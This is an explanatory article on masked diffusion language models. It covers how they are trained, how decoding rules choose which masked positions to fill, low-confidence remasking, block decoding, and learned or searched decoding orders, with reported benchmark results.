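# Masked diffusion language models: decoding order, remasking and reliability

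## How a masked diffusion model is trained and how it writes

A masked diffusion model is a language model that writes by filling in blanks. It starts from a row of identical placeholder symbols, called masks, and replaces them with tokens (words or pieces of words) over several passes, in any order and often several at a time. Most chatbots instead use autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time from left to right, with each token depending only on those before it.

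Researchers first applied diffusion to text in 2021. Since 2025, open diffusion language models have been large enough to compare with ordinary chatbots, and there has been a commercial line, Mercury, sold mainly on speed. Filling in blanks in any order creates problems that left-to-right generation does not have. The method needs a rule for choosing which blank to fill next, tokens filled in the same pass can conflict, and a bad early token stays unless the method can remove it. Whether the resulting text is more or less reliable depends a good deal on how the model is trained and decoded.

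### The training task

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. An autoregressive model gets that probability by multiplying its predictions for each token in turn:

> p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. It holds for any order of the tokens, so one could just as well begin with the last token or the seventh. Masked diffusion training drops the left-to-right order.

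Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, give the recipe in a simple form for LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each training text the procedure draws a number t at random between 0 and 1. It then replaces each token with a mask with probability t, independently of the others. At t = 0.1 most of the text survives; at t = 0.9 only a few scattered words do. The network is a Transformer, the same design that autoregressive models use. It takes the damaged text and outputs, for every masked position at once, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The loss counts the masked positions only:

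> loss = −(1/t) · Σ log p(correct token at position i | visible tokens), summed over the masked positions i

The word "diffusion" comes from image generation, where a model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to a picture. Masked diffusion models use masks instead of noise. Time t runs from 0 (clean text) to 1 (all masks) as masks are added, and generation runs from 1 to 0. The share of masked tokens need not grow linearly with t. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the general form, in which the probability that a token stays unmasked can follow any decreasing curve. Nie and colleagues use a straight line because they assume that the information in a text is, on average, proportional to its number of tokens.

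For example, suppose the four-token text "Rain fell all night" is masked with t = 0.5 and the masks land on the second and fourth tokens, so the network receives "Rain □ all □". If it gives "fell" a probability of 0.25 and "night" a probability of 0.8, the negative log probabilities are −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 and −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, which add up to 1.61. Dividing by t gives a loss of about 3.22 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The LLaDA training algorithm also divides by the length of the text, which would give about 0.80 nats per token.

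Dividing by t keeps heavily masked texts from dominating training because they contribute more terms to the sum. About half of the tokens contribute a term at t = 0.5, and only about a tenth do at t = 0.1. The weight makes each masking level count as though it covered the whole text. The varying level distinguishes this method from older masked language models such as BERT, which mask a fixed share of the tokens. Generation starts from fully masked text, and a network trained only on lightly masked text would not have been trained for that.

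### Why this trains every order at once

Suppose we write a text of n tokens in random order. When m tokens are still missing, each is equally likely to come next, so the expected loss on the next token is the average of −log p over the m masked positions. Adding up these averages from m = n down to m = 1 gives the expected loss on the whole text. A training step computes only one of these averages, for an m picked at random, and multiplies it by n, which gives the same total on average. That amounts to summing −log p over the m masked positions with weight n/m. In the example, n is 4 and m is 2, so the weight is 2, which equals the 1/t from before.

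Nie and colleagues credit Ou and colleagues (2024) with proving that hiding exactly m tokens gives the same expected loss as hiding each token with probability t. Independent masking is noisier, though, so it needs more than 1,000 random maskings to give a stable estimate of a text's likelihood, compared with 128 for a fixed count. Ou and colleagues also proved that the network doesn't need t as an input, since the visible tokens already determine the right prediction.

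The random-order picture also explains why the loss is a bound on the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to real text. If a model writes one token at a time in a random order, the probability of a text is the average of the probabilities it has under the different orders. With two equally likely orders that give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, the average is 0.125, so the negative log-likelihood is −ln 0.125 ≈ 2.08 nats. The loss instead averages the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, which gives (1.61 + 3.00)/2 ≈ 2.30 nats. By Jensen's inequality, the second figure can never be lower than the first, so training minimizes an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. The two are equal only if all orders give the text the same probability, as they would in a perfect model but do not in a real one.

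An autoregressive model has a single order and no such gap, so the likelihoods of the two kinds of model are hard to compare. An earlier study from 2024, by some of the same researchers, estimated that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood. Nie and colleagues answer that the diffusion figure is only a bound, and that likelihood is an indirect guide to task performance. Both points are fair, but some of the difference is probably real, because the masked task is harder. For a four-token text, an autoregressive model has to learn four predictions. A masked diffusion model has to learn 32, because it must predict each token from any subset of the other three, including none.

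The extra work should produce a model that can reason from right to left as well as from left to right. Nie and colleagues tested this on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, asking models for the next line or the previous one. LLaDA got 48.8% of the next lines and 42.4% of the previous ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 82.7% and 34.3%, and the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B got 75.9% and 38.0%. LLaDA's two scores are the closest together, but partly because its forward score is so low. Its backward score is 4.4 points higher than Qwen's, which is hard to call the "large margin" that Nie and colleagues describe.

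### Writing a sentence from masks

Generation begins with the prompt followed by a row of masks. A step is one pass of the network over the whole text, after which the decoder commits one or more tokens, meaning that it puts them in place of masks and later steps treat them as given. Suppose the prompt is "Where does the Danube end?", the answer has eight positions (with the full stop as a token), and the decoder has four steps. A run might go like this:

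| Steps done | Masks left | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | 6 | □ Danube □ □ □ □ □ . |
| 2 | 4 | The Danube □ □ □ □ Sea . |
| 3 | 2 | The Danube □ into □ Black Sea . |
| 4 | 0 | The Danube flows into the Black Sea . |

In the first step, the network predicts tokens for all eight positions. The decoder keeps two and discards the other six. In the second step, the network predicts the remaining six again, now with "Danube" and the full stop among the visible tokens. The process repeats until no masks remain.

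The reverse of the masking process determines how many predictions to keep. When the decoder moves from time t to an earlier time s, each new prediction turns back into a mask with probability s/t. With four equal steps, that probability is 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and then 0, so the decoder keeps two of the eight tokens per step on average. In theory it should choose which ones to keep at random, but decoders usually keep the predictions with the highest probability, and the choice of rule has large effects of its own.

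The model filled in "flows" when "into" and "Black Sea" were already in place to its right. It could do this because it uses bidirectional attention. Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets each position draw on information from other positions, and bidirectional attention covers both earlier and later ones. An autoregressive model restricts attention to earlier positions, so it would have had to choose the verb first and then an ending to fit it.

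This example shows two weaknesses. First, the last step fills "flows" and "the" together, predicting each without taking the other into account. This does no harm here, but if the two open positions had been the verb and its preposition, the decoder could have combined "flows into" and "ends in" to get "ends into". This is the independence error. Second, a committed token is final, because the reverse process keeps a visible token unchanged with probability 1. If the first step had committed "Rhine", every later step would have built on it.

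Decoding with LLaDA also takes more computation per step than autoregressive decoding. An autoregressive model can store its intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them, since later tokens cannot change them. In LLaDA, each newly committed token can change the results at every position, so the model cannot use this store (the KV cache) and must process the whole text again at every step. Such a decoder saves time only if it commits several tokens per step. For the published LLaDA scores on tasks that required a written answer, Nie and colleagues instead used one step for each position in the answer, and they found that the base model's accuracy rose as the number of steps approached that limit. The scores are therefore evidence that the training works, but they provide little information about speed.

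### Fixed length and block decoding

An autoregressive model stops when it produces an end token, but a masked diffusion model fills a row of masks whose length is fixed in advance. LLaDA learns to handle short answers in its second stage of training, supervised fine-tuning on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, in which only the response is masked. Responses shorter than others in the same batch are padded with end tokens, which the network learns to predict like any other token. During generation, the network fills surplus positions with end tokens, which the software then removes.

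The evidence on how well this works comes from GSM8K, one of four test sets on which most measurements of these models rest:

- GSM8K: word problems in grade-school mathematics that take a few steps of arithmetic, with a mark for the final number.
- MATH-500: 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics at high-school level.
- HumanEval: 164 short Python functions to write from a description, which automatic tests then check.
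- MBPP: about a thousand entry-level Python tasks, also with automatic tests.

Nie and colleagues ran LLaDA on GSM8K with rows of 256, 512 and 1,024 masks. The base model, before fine-tuning, scored 62.5%, 64.7% and 65.9%. The fine-tuned model, LLaDA Instruct, scored 75.3%, 73.8% and 75.3%. So having more masks than the answer needs does little harm. GSM8K answers are short, so the test doesn't show what happens when an answer needs more tokens than the row has masks.

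The end tokens cause a stranger problem. The same researchers compared three ways of choosing which predictions to commit, with 512 positions and 256 steps. The first chose at random, and the second used low-confidence remasking, which keeps the most probable predictions and discards the rest (despite its name, it never reopens a committed token). The third applied that rule within blocks of 32 positions, finishing each block before starting the next.

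| GSM8K accuracy (%) | LLaDA Base | LLaDA Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.3 | 72.0 |
| Low-confidence remasking | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Low-confidence remasking in blocks | 64.4 | 73.8 |

Committing the most probable tokens first raises the base model's score by 12 points but severely degrades the fine-tuned model's performance. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the end tokens used as padding in the training data. The fine-tuned model has seen so many of them that it predicts them with high probability, so they fill the answer before the model has written any working. Generating in blocks from left to right prevents this, because the model can't fill later positions until it has finished the earlier blocks.

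This procedure, called block decoding, fills consecutive blocks from left to right, with free order only inside the current block. The LLaDA base model, which never trained on padding, gains nothing from it, so for LLaDA it seems to repair a side effect of the fine-tuning data. It also removes much of the freedom of order. For LLaDA Instruct's reported GSM8K score, Nie and colleagues used 256 positions in blocks of eight, which is close to writing from left to right. For MATH they used no blocks. The block length therefore matters when interpreting any result about "any-order" generation.

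Blocks can also be part of the training. *Taming Masked Diffusion Language Models via Consistency Trajectory Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the block diffusion of Arriola and colleagues (2025) as autoregressive from block to block, with diffusion within each block. Such a model can keep adding blocks until the text is finished, so it needs no fixed length. Volodymyr Kuleshov's tutorial *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (2026) presents block diffusion, under the heading of flexible length, as one of the components of recent open models.

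### From D3PM to Mercury 3

Work from before 2025 is now historical, and most of it concerns small models. D3PM, by Austin and colleagues (2021), adapted diffusion to discrete symbols and proposed four ways of damaging a sentence: swapping tokens for random ones, masking them, and two schemes that favour swaps between neighbouring or similar tokens. Masking became the dominant choice, though random swaps have since returned as random-token diffusion. In 2022 several groups tried another approach, which represents words as continuous vectors and adds the same kind of noise as in images. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), a history by a researcher who worked on that approach, reports that it nearly disappeared after 2023. One likely reason is that Gulrajani and Hashimoto found that year that a continuous model was 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one. The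 author calls this explanation speculative and reports that the approach is making a comeback in 2026.

Masked diffusion took roughly its present form in June 2024, when Sahoo and colleagues presented MDLM in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* and Shi and colleagues presented MD4. Both papers reduced a complicated likelihood bound to the weighted cross-entropy that LLaDA uses. After that, training a masked diffusion model took little more than an ordinary Transformer and a random masking routine.

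LLaDA, from Renmin University of China and Ant Group in February 2025, applied masked diffusion at a larger scale. Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and compared it with Meta's LLaMA3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion. LLaDA's base model scored higher on GSM8K (70.7% against 53.1%), about the same on HumanEval (33.5% against 34.2%) and lower on MBPP (38.2% against 47.4%). The two models' training data differ, and the researchers suspect that data quality explains both the strong and the weak results. A fairer comparison is with the autoregressive models they trained on LLaDA's data. The two kinds of model performed about equally well across six tasks, but only the smallest pair, at about 1.5 billion parameters, shared the same architecture.

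Later in 2025, Ye and colleagues trained Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model, with less compute than LLaDA required. According to *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they started from the weights of a trained autoregressive model and retrained it to fill in masks. LLaDA's pre-training had no preferred direction, whereas Dream's initial weights had been trained only to predict the next token. If Dream tends to write from left to right, it may have inherited that tendency from those weights rather than developed it through masked diffusion.

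Larger models have also been made by conversion. In December 2025, *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the family to 100 billion parameters, also starting from autoregressive weights despite its name. LLaDA2.2 followed on 27 July 2026 and, according to Yicai's *蚂蚁正式发布LLaDA2.2* (2026), added a form of editing and reinforcement learning from feedback so that the model can correct errors while it works as an agent. Training from scratch has also continued. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) kept LLaDA's size and masking objective but used 12 trillion tokens. The instruction-tuned version of the resulting model, iLLaDA, scored 14.5 points higher than LLaDA on MATH and 16.5 points higher on HumanEval. Much of LLaDA's weakness in code therefore came from its training and data rather than from a fixed limit of the method.

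Mercury is made by Inception, a California company. Its chief executive, Ermon, dates the first version to February 2025 in *The Next Step for dLLMs* and calls it the first diffusion language model on the market. On 24 February 2026, the company announced Mercury 2 as the first diffusion model for reasoning, that is, for working through a problem at length before answering (Inception, 2026). Ermon's *Introducing Mercury 2* reports a speed of 1,009 tokens a second. After an intermediate version, Mercury 2.5, Inception released its current flagship, Mercury 3, on 19 October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, produces 1,068 tokens a second and has a context window of a million tokens, up from 260,000 in Mercury 2.5.

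Inception compared Mercury 3 with three fast, inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, GLM-5.3 Flash from Zhipu and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. All three are a class below the strongest models their makers sell. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reports that Mercury 3 beat them on a range of Inception's own tests and ran four to eight times faster. Google built an open diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, from the autoregressive Gemma 4. Comet's *Diffusion Language Models, From Scratch to Production* reports that DiffusionGemma runs at up to four times the speed of Gemma 4, with some loss of quality.

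The commercial models are of limited use for studying reliability. *Text Generation by Diffusion* noted at the time that Inception had not disclosed the first Mercury's size, data or training methods. The company's later announcements describe refining many tokens in parallel but don't explain how the model chooses or revises them. Most measurements come from LLaDA, Dream and other open models of 7 to 26 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to a model like Mercury 3.

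## Choosing which position to fill next

Standard masking hides every position at the same rate, so in theory a masked diffusion model should fill its blanks in random order, as *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (2026) points out. Most decoders use some other order. On one set of Sudoku puzzles, changing the rule for choosing the next position raised the share solved by the same small network from 7% to 89%. The effect of order is easiest to see when the decoder commits one token per step, since that rules out the independence error.

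### When the order makes no difference

*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a network predicts every masked token perfectly, all filling orders produce the same distribution of texts, whatever the texts' length. For example, suppose 35% of a café's customers order hot tea, 25% hot coffee and 40% iced coffee, and a model that has learned these shares exactly has two blanks to fill. Working from left to right, it writes "hot" with probability 0.60 and then "tea" with probability 0.35/0.60 ≈ 0.58, so it produces "hot tea" 35% of the time. Working from right to left, it writes "tea" with probability 0.35 and then "hot" with probability 1, which again gives 35%.

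*Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions, building on earlier work by Hayakawa and colleagues. The model's predictions must be consistent with one another, meaning that they all come from a single joint probability distribution over whole texts, but they don't have to be accurate. The decoder must choose each position without regard to the token it samples there, and it must sample at temperature 1.

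Before sampling from a prediction, the decoder can apply a temperature T, which means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. T = 1 changes nothing, lower values favour likely tokens, and at T = 0 the decoder always takes the most likely one. At T = 0, order matters even for the perfect café model. Decoding from left to right gives "hot" (0.60) and then "tea" (0.58). Decoding from right to left gives "coffee" (0.65) and then "iced" (0.40/0.65 ≈ 0.62), and iced coffee is the most popular drink. Accuracy tests often use T = 0, so part of the order effect they measure would remain even if the model were perfect.

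Real models are imperfect, and training does not force their predictions to agree with one another. Che and colleagues tested LLaDA and Dream for such disagreement by generating 120 stories for each of 60 prompts about people in various occupations, at T = 1 and one token per step. The stories had the same proportions of female and male protagonists in random order as in most-confident-first order, so the test found no inconsistency. But it covered only one feature of simple stories and is weak evidence about problems with a single right answer.

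### Some blanks are much harder than others

Kim and colleagues argue that some of the prediction problems in masked training are too hard for any practical network. They consider texts in which some tokens are random and the rest follow from them. For instance, a text might list the colours of many points, each drawn at random from five, and then state for pairs of points whether their colours differ. Writing the colours first is easy because any colour will do and each later statement depends on only two colours.

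When the masks cover all the colours and most of the statements, the model must find a colouring that fits the statements still visible to predict a colour, which is a well-studied puzzle. If each point must differ from an average of between about 13.2 and 16 others, the statements contain enough information to estimate the colours, but under a conjecture from statistical physics no algorithm can do so in polynomial time, so more training would not help. Random masking regularly produces such problems at some masking levels, but a decoder that fills in the colours first avoids them.

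Order matters less for ordinary text. Kim and colleagues scored a masked diffusion model on web text and got a loss of 3.171 from left to right, 3.212 in a partly shuffled order and 3.245 in random order. They also trained separate networks, each on one fixed order, and these did worse the further their order was from left to right.

*Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares 16 masking patterns for each question, all with the same number of masks. With 32 masks, LLaDA's error rate was 10.5% on the patterns that left the least uncertainty upstream of the answer and 39.0% on those that left the most. Dream's rates were 21.1% and 51.0%. The comparison includes only questions that the model got right under some patterns and wrong under others, which makes the gap larger than it would be across all questions. Because the questions and the number of masks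 were the same on both sides, the difference comes from where the masks were placed.

### Five rules for picking a position

Write pᵢ(v) for the probability that the model gives to token v at masked position i. Five simple rules are in common use, at least as baselines:

- Random: pick any masked position with equal probability.
- Left-to-right: pick the leftmost masked position.
- Top probability: pick the position with the largest maxᵥ pᵢ(v).
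- Margin: pick the position with the largest pᵢ(v₁) − pᵢ(v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are its two most likely tokens.
- Lowest entropy: pick the position with the smallest −Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v), a measure of how widely the prediction is spread over the vocabulary.

*JustOPD* (2026) credits the top-probability rule to Chang and colleagues, who used it for images in 2022, and the entropy rule to the makers of Dream. Kim and colleagues proposed the margin rule.

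The rules can all disagree. Take four masked positions and a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D:

| Position | A | B | C | D | Top probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.52 | **0.36** | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | **0.69** |

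Left-to-right order picks position 1, and top probability picks position 2. The margin rule picks position 3, where B is much more probable than any other token. The entropy rule picks position 4, where two tokens have almost no probability and the other two are nearly tied. Random order picks each position a quarter of the time.

The three uncertainty rules disagree in this way only when no blank is nearly certain, because otherwise they all pick a nearly certain blank. If the top token at a position has probability p, its margin over the second most likely token is at least 2p − 1, so a top probability of 0.95 guarantees a margin of at least 0.90.

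These three rules share a principle, which is to fill the easy positions first. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, give a reason for it. An early mistake distorts every later prediction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the expected error at a step is at most α times the entropy there, plus λ times the error from earlier steps, plus a constant. That puts an upper bound on the total error of an n-token text, in which the entropy at step t has this weight:

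> weight = α · (1 + λ)ⁿ⁻ᵗ

With λ = 0.1 and ten steps, the first position counts 1.1⁹ ≈ 2.4 times as much as the last. If the predictions are exact, the expected entropies add up to the same total in any order, again by the chain rule. Changing the order therefore only moves uncertainty between early and late steps, and the bound is lower when the uncertainty comes late. This advantage grows with λ, so a model that handles its own mistakes poorly should gain more from leaving uncertain positions until late.

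This result supports easy-first as a general tendency but doesn't show that it is the best order. It only bounds the error, and picking the easiest blank at each step may not give the lowest weighted sum. For example, a comma is often easy to predict, but filling it in gives the model little information about the rest of the text. Filling in one uncertain word can make a dozen others nearly certain.

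### Low-confidence remasking works differently

LLaDA's default rule, low-confidence remasking, is missing from the list because it samples tokens before it chooses a position. Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, set it beside top-probability selection, the procedure that applies the top-probability rule and then samples:

1. Top-probability selection finds the masked position whose most likely token has the highest probability, samples a token at that position and commits it.
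2. Low-confidence remasking samples a token at every masked position, looks up the probability that the model gives to each sampled token, commits the sample with the highest probability and discards the others.

At temperature zero the two procedures give the same result, because every sample is the most probable token at its position. The most probable sample is therefore also the most probable token overall. In the table above, both procedures commit A at position 2.

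At T = 1 they differ. Top-probability selection still goes to position 2 but now commits B there 30% of the time. Under low-confidence remasking, a B sampled at position 2 has a score of 0.30 and always loses, because position 4 can only produce a C with 0.55 or a D with 0.45. Working through the possible samples gives these probabilities for the token that the decoder commits:

| Committed token | Top-probability selection | Low-confidence remasking |
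|---|---|---|
| A at position 2 | 60% | 60% |
| B at position 2 | 30% | 0% |
| C or D at position 2 | 10% | 0% |
| C at position 4 | 0% | 22% |
| B at position 3 | 0% | 9.4% |
| D at position 4 | 0% | 8.6% |

Low-confidence remasking commits the selected position's top token in 91% of cases, compared with 60% for top-probability selection. This bias grows with the number of masks. Jeon and colleagues analyze the case where m masked positions have the same prediction, with a top token of probability c at the sampling temperature. Top-probability selection commits a different token with probability 1 − c. Low-confidence remasking does so with probability (1 − c)ᵐ, because it commits the top token if any of the m positions samples it. With c = 0.1 and 128 masks, these probabilities are 90% and 0.00014%.

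Real predictions differ from position to position, but LLaDA shows the same pattern. On GSM8K at T = 1.2, with 128 positions in one block, Jeon and colleagues found that 37.6% of the tokens committed by top-probability selection were not the most probable ones at their positions, compared with 0.7% under low-confidence remasking. Low-confidence remasking reduces the variety of answers because raising the temperature changes the tokens it samples much more than the tokens it commits.

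Low-confidence remasking also breaks one of the conditions under which order is harmless, because it chooses positions based on the sampled tokens, so even a perfect model would produce the wrong distribution of texts. Che and colleagues note that Dream's example code avoids this problem by ordering positions by entropy. The two most widely used open models, LLaDA and Dream, therefore differ in a setting that researchers rarely report. Changing one line of LLaDA's code corrects the problem.

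Researchers often call both top-probability selection and low-confidence remasking "confidence-based decoding". Jeon and colleagues list four papers that describe top-probability selection but whose released code uses low-confidence remasking at temperatures above zero. This mismatch doesn't affect results at temperature zero, but readers can't tell from the rule's name alone which procedure produced sampled results.

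### Sudoku and the case for an adaptive order

Kim and colleagues argued in 2025 that if some masked problems are hard and others easy, a decoder might avoid the hard ones by choosing its order as it goes. They first tested this on artificial texts with 100 random tokens and 200 tokens computed from them. Their model got 62.8% of the computed tokens right in random order, below the 75% that guessing achieves, and 88.9% in an adaptive order.

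The result on logic puzzles drew attention. A Sudoku has no fixed solving order, because which cells are easy depends on the clues, and filling one makes others easy. Kim and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model with only 6 million parameters on puzzles that seven standard techniques can solve without trial and error. They also tested it on harder puzzles that need other techniques or backtracking. For zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who has which attributes, they used a model of 19 million parameters. They compared these models with autoregressive models of 42 million parameters.

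| Puzzles solved (%) | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, random order | 6.9 | 3.6 | 76.9 |
| Masked diffusion, top probability | 18.5 | 9.4 | 98.5 |
| Masked diffusion, margin | 89.5 | 49.9 | 98.3 |
| Autoregressive | 9.7 | – | 80.3 |
| Autoregressive, taught a solving order | 87.2 | 32.6 | 91.2 |

The last row is a demanding comparison because that model's training data included a good solving order for each puzzle. The masked diffusion model was trained without these orders and still did better on all three sets. It had evidently learned enough to identify which cells were safe to fill, but filling cells in random order makes no use of this.

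Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between the margin and top-probability rules to cells with two strong candidates. A cell split 50–50 between a 3 and a 7 has a fairly high top probability, but either digit is as likely to be wrong as right. The margin is zero, so the margin rule leaves the cell for later.

The evidence for adaptive order has held up better than the evidence that the margin rule is the best way to choose it. In *Scheduling Thoughts*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on a million Sudoku puzzles from another collection. It solved 62.7% of puzzles in random order, 82.0% with top probability, 81.0% with lowest entropy and 80.0% with the margin. The three adaptive rules probably scored similarly because a better-trained model can usually fill at least one cell with near certainty, and the rules then lead to the same choice. *What Makes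 a Good Unmasking Policy?* (2026) trained small networks to decide which tokens to commit and how many. It also found no consistent gain from giving them the margin as well as the top probability.

### Learning an order from the correct answers

A rule based on the model's own confidence fails where the model is confidently wrong. Asano, Kozuno and colleagues (2026), in *Where-to-Unmask*, asked how much better a decoder could do if it knew where that happens. They used the correct text to score each masked position:

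> ground-truth margin = p(correct token) − p(most likely wrong token)

The decoder fills the position with the largest ground-truth margin, one per step. It still writes the model's own top token there, right or wrong, so the correct text affects only the order. Asano and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream separately on GSM8K, MATH, Sudoku and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated facts. They also trained a second network, the planner, to imitate the order without access to the correct text. The results for LLaDA were:

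| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH | Sudoku | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Left-to-right | 50.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| Top probability | 60.0 | 21.5 | 10.5 | 63.5 |
| Margin | 60.5 | 18.0 | 11.0 | 65.5 |
| Ground-truth margin | 84.5 | 41.5 | 99.5 | 84.0 |
| Planner | 70.5 | 28.5 | 8.5 | 68.5 |

Dream gained similarly from the ground-truth margin, which raised its GSM8K score from 39.0% with the ordinary margin to 85.5%.

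These figures overstate what a better order could achieve. The ground-truth margin is negative wherever the model's top token is wrong, so the decoder delays those positions until the surrounding text has corrected the prediction or no other positions are left. This amounts to checking each token against the answer key before committing it, which no decoder can do in use. The Sudoku score of 99.5% mostly shows how much this check helps.

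Asano and colleagues used the same set-up to test when the order matters. They divided each run into ten equal ranges of steps and, in one range at a time, replaced the ground-truth order with the ordinary margin or a random order. On most tasks, accuracy fell much more when the replacement was in the earliest ranges than in the late ones. In another test, the decoder followed the ground-truth order for the first n% of steps and the ordinary margin after that. Following the ground-truth order for about half the run recovered nearly all of the gain. Both findings fit Zhang and colleagues' bound, which gives early steps more weight. LLaDA on Sudoku was an exception, because using the ordinary margin in the early steps did little harm, though using a random order there did harm accuracy.

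The planner is another copy of LLaDA with a small scoring network on top. Its input is the prompt, the current partly masked text, and a version of that text with every mask filled by the model's top guess. It learns to rank the masked positions as the ground-truth margin would. Because early steps matter most, the decoder uses the planner for the first half of the run and then switches to the ordinary margin.

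The planner beat the margin rule by 10 points on GSM8K, about the same on MATH, and 3 points on StrategyQA, but did 2.5 points worse on Sudoku. Using the planner for the whole run cut its GSM8K score to 63.5%, and removing the guesses from its input cut it to 62.5%. The planner is as large as the model it guides, so it adds a substantial pass to every step in which it runs. The baseline is also weak. In tests by Xu and colleagues, LLaDA Instruct scored about 79% on GSM8K with a fixed rule and blocks of 64, which is higher than the version tested with the planner scored even with its help.

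### Learning an order from the model's own likelihood

Xu and colleagues also train with correct texts, but they let the policy discover the order. During training, the policy picks a position, the procedure reveals the correct token there, and the reward is the log probability that the model had given to that token. An order i₁, i₂, …, iₙ earns the sum:

> reward = Σₜ log p(correct token at position iₜ | correct tokens revealed so far)

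For the café model, every decoding order would receive the same reward on "hot tea", ln 0.35 ≈ −1.05. With a perfect model, the policy therefore has nothing to learn. With an imperfect model, the reward is higher for orders in which each token is predictable by the time its turn comes. The reward also depends on later steps, so a policy can do better by first revealing a less certain token that makes the others easier to predict.

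The policy that chooses the next position is a small network that takes the diffusion model's internal features as input, while the diffusion model stays fixed. Training samples several orders for the same text and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Xu and colleagues trained the policy on only 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 91.8% of puzzles, compared with 82.0% for the best fixed rule. An order based on human solving techniques solved 76.6%, less than any of the three uncertainty rules.

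The human order was a poor match for that particular model, but it works well once the model is fine-tuned on it. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model along the human order, it solved 97.8% of the puzzles, compared with 97.5% when they fine-tuned it along the learned order. Much of the benefit of a good order therefore seems to come from matching it to the mask patterns on which the model does well, which can be done by changing either the order or the model. *Stop Training for the Worst* adapts the model from the start, by changing the masking during training to resemble the patterns that a decoder produces.

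With LLaDA, the learned order raised accuracy from 64% to 76% on GSM8K and from 39.5% to 41% on MBPP. The gain in mathematics depends heavily on the decoder's block length. Xu and colleagues trained the policy on code and applied it to GSM8K with 256 positions. Without blocks, it scored 71.3%, 8.5 points above the best fixed rule. With blocks of 64 and 32 positions, it scored 79.7% and 80.3%, less than a point above the best fixed rule in each case. Blocks alone raised the best fixed-rule score from about 63% to over 79%, a larger gain than the learned order brought. Blocks also prevent the decoder from filling in the final answer before the working, and the policy may have been learning to avoid the same kind of mistake.

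Xu and colleagues also point out that the policy trains on texts in which every revealed token is correct, but in use it has to work with the model's mistakes. Training the policy on whether the final answer is right would avoid this mismatch, but it gave similar or lower accuracy in their tests.

Learned orders have also helped outside mathematics. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) reports that a network for choosing the order outperformed fixed rules on constraint puzzles, proteins, code and general text, while adding less than 1% to the model's parameters.

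### Searching over orders and tokens together

The methods so far follow one path through the blanks and never compare it with another. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search*, keep several partly filled texts at once, in a method they call Order-Token Search. It adapts beam search, a standard technique for autoregressive models:

1. Start with K copies of the fully masked text.
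2. Fill the next block of each copy in several ways, varying both the positions chosen and the tokens sampled.
3. Score every resulting candidate, keep the best K and go on to the next block.
4. After the last block, return the candidate with the highest score.

Scoring candidates is difficult because the model handles half-finished texts with many masks badly, so the likelihoods it assigns them are unreliable. Shen and colleagues instead let the model provisionally complete the whole text, then mask only the newly filled block again and measure the probability the model assigns to that block's tokens in that context. A candidate's score is the sum of these log probabilities over all its blocks. When they scored all the blocks so far together instead, LLaDA's average accuracy over four tasks fell from 39.7% to 32.6%.

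One of the four tasks is Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The scores below are for LLaDA, averaged over texts of 64, 128, 256 and 512 positions, which makes them lower than figures for long texts alone:

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 62.3 | 26.0 | 12.7 | 23.0 |
| Low-confidence remasking | 67.0 | 29.0 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
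| Low-confidence remasking with voting | 70.7 | 29.7 | 20.7 | 20.9 |
| Left-to-right beam search | 68.7 | 31.0 | 21.2 | 27.3 |
| Order-Token Search | 70.1 | 32.8 | 28.4 | 27.4 |

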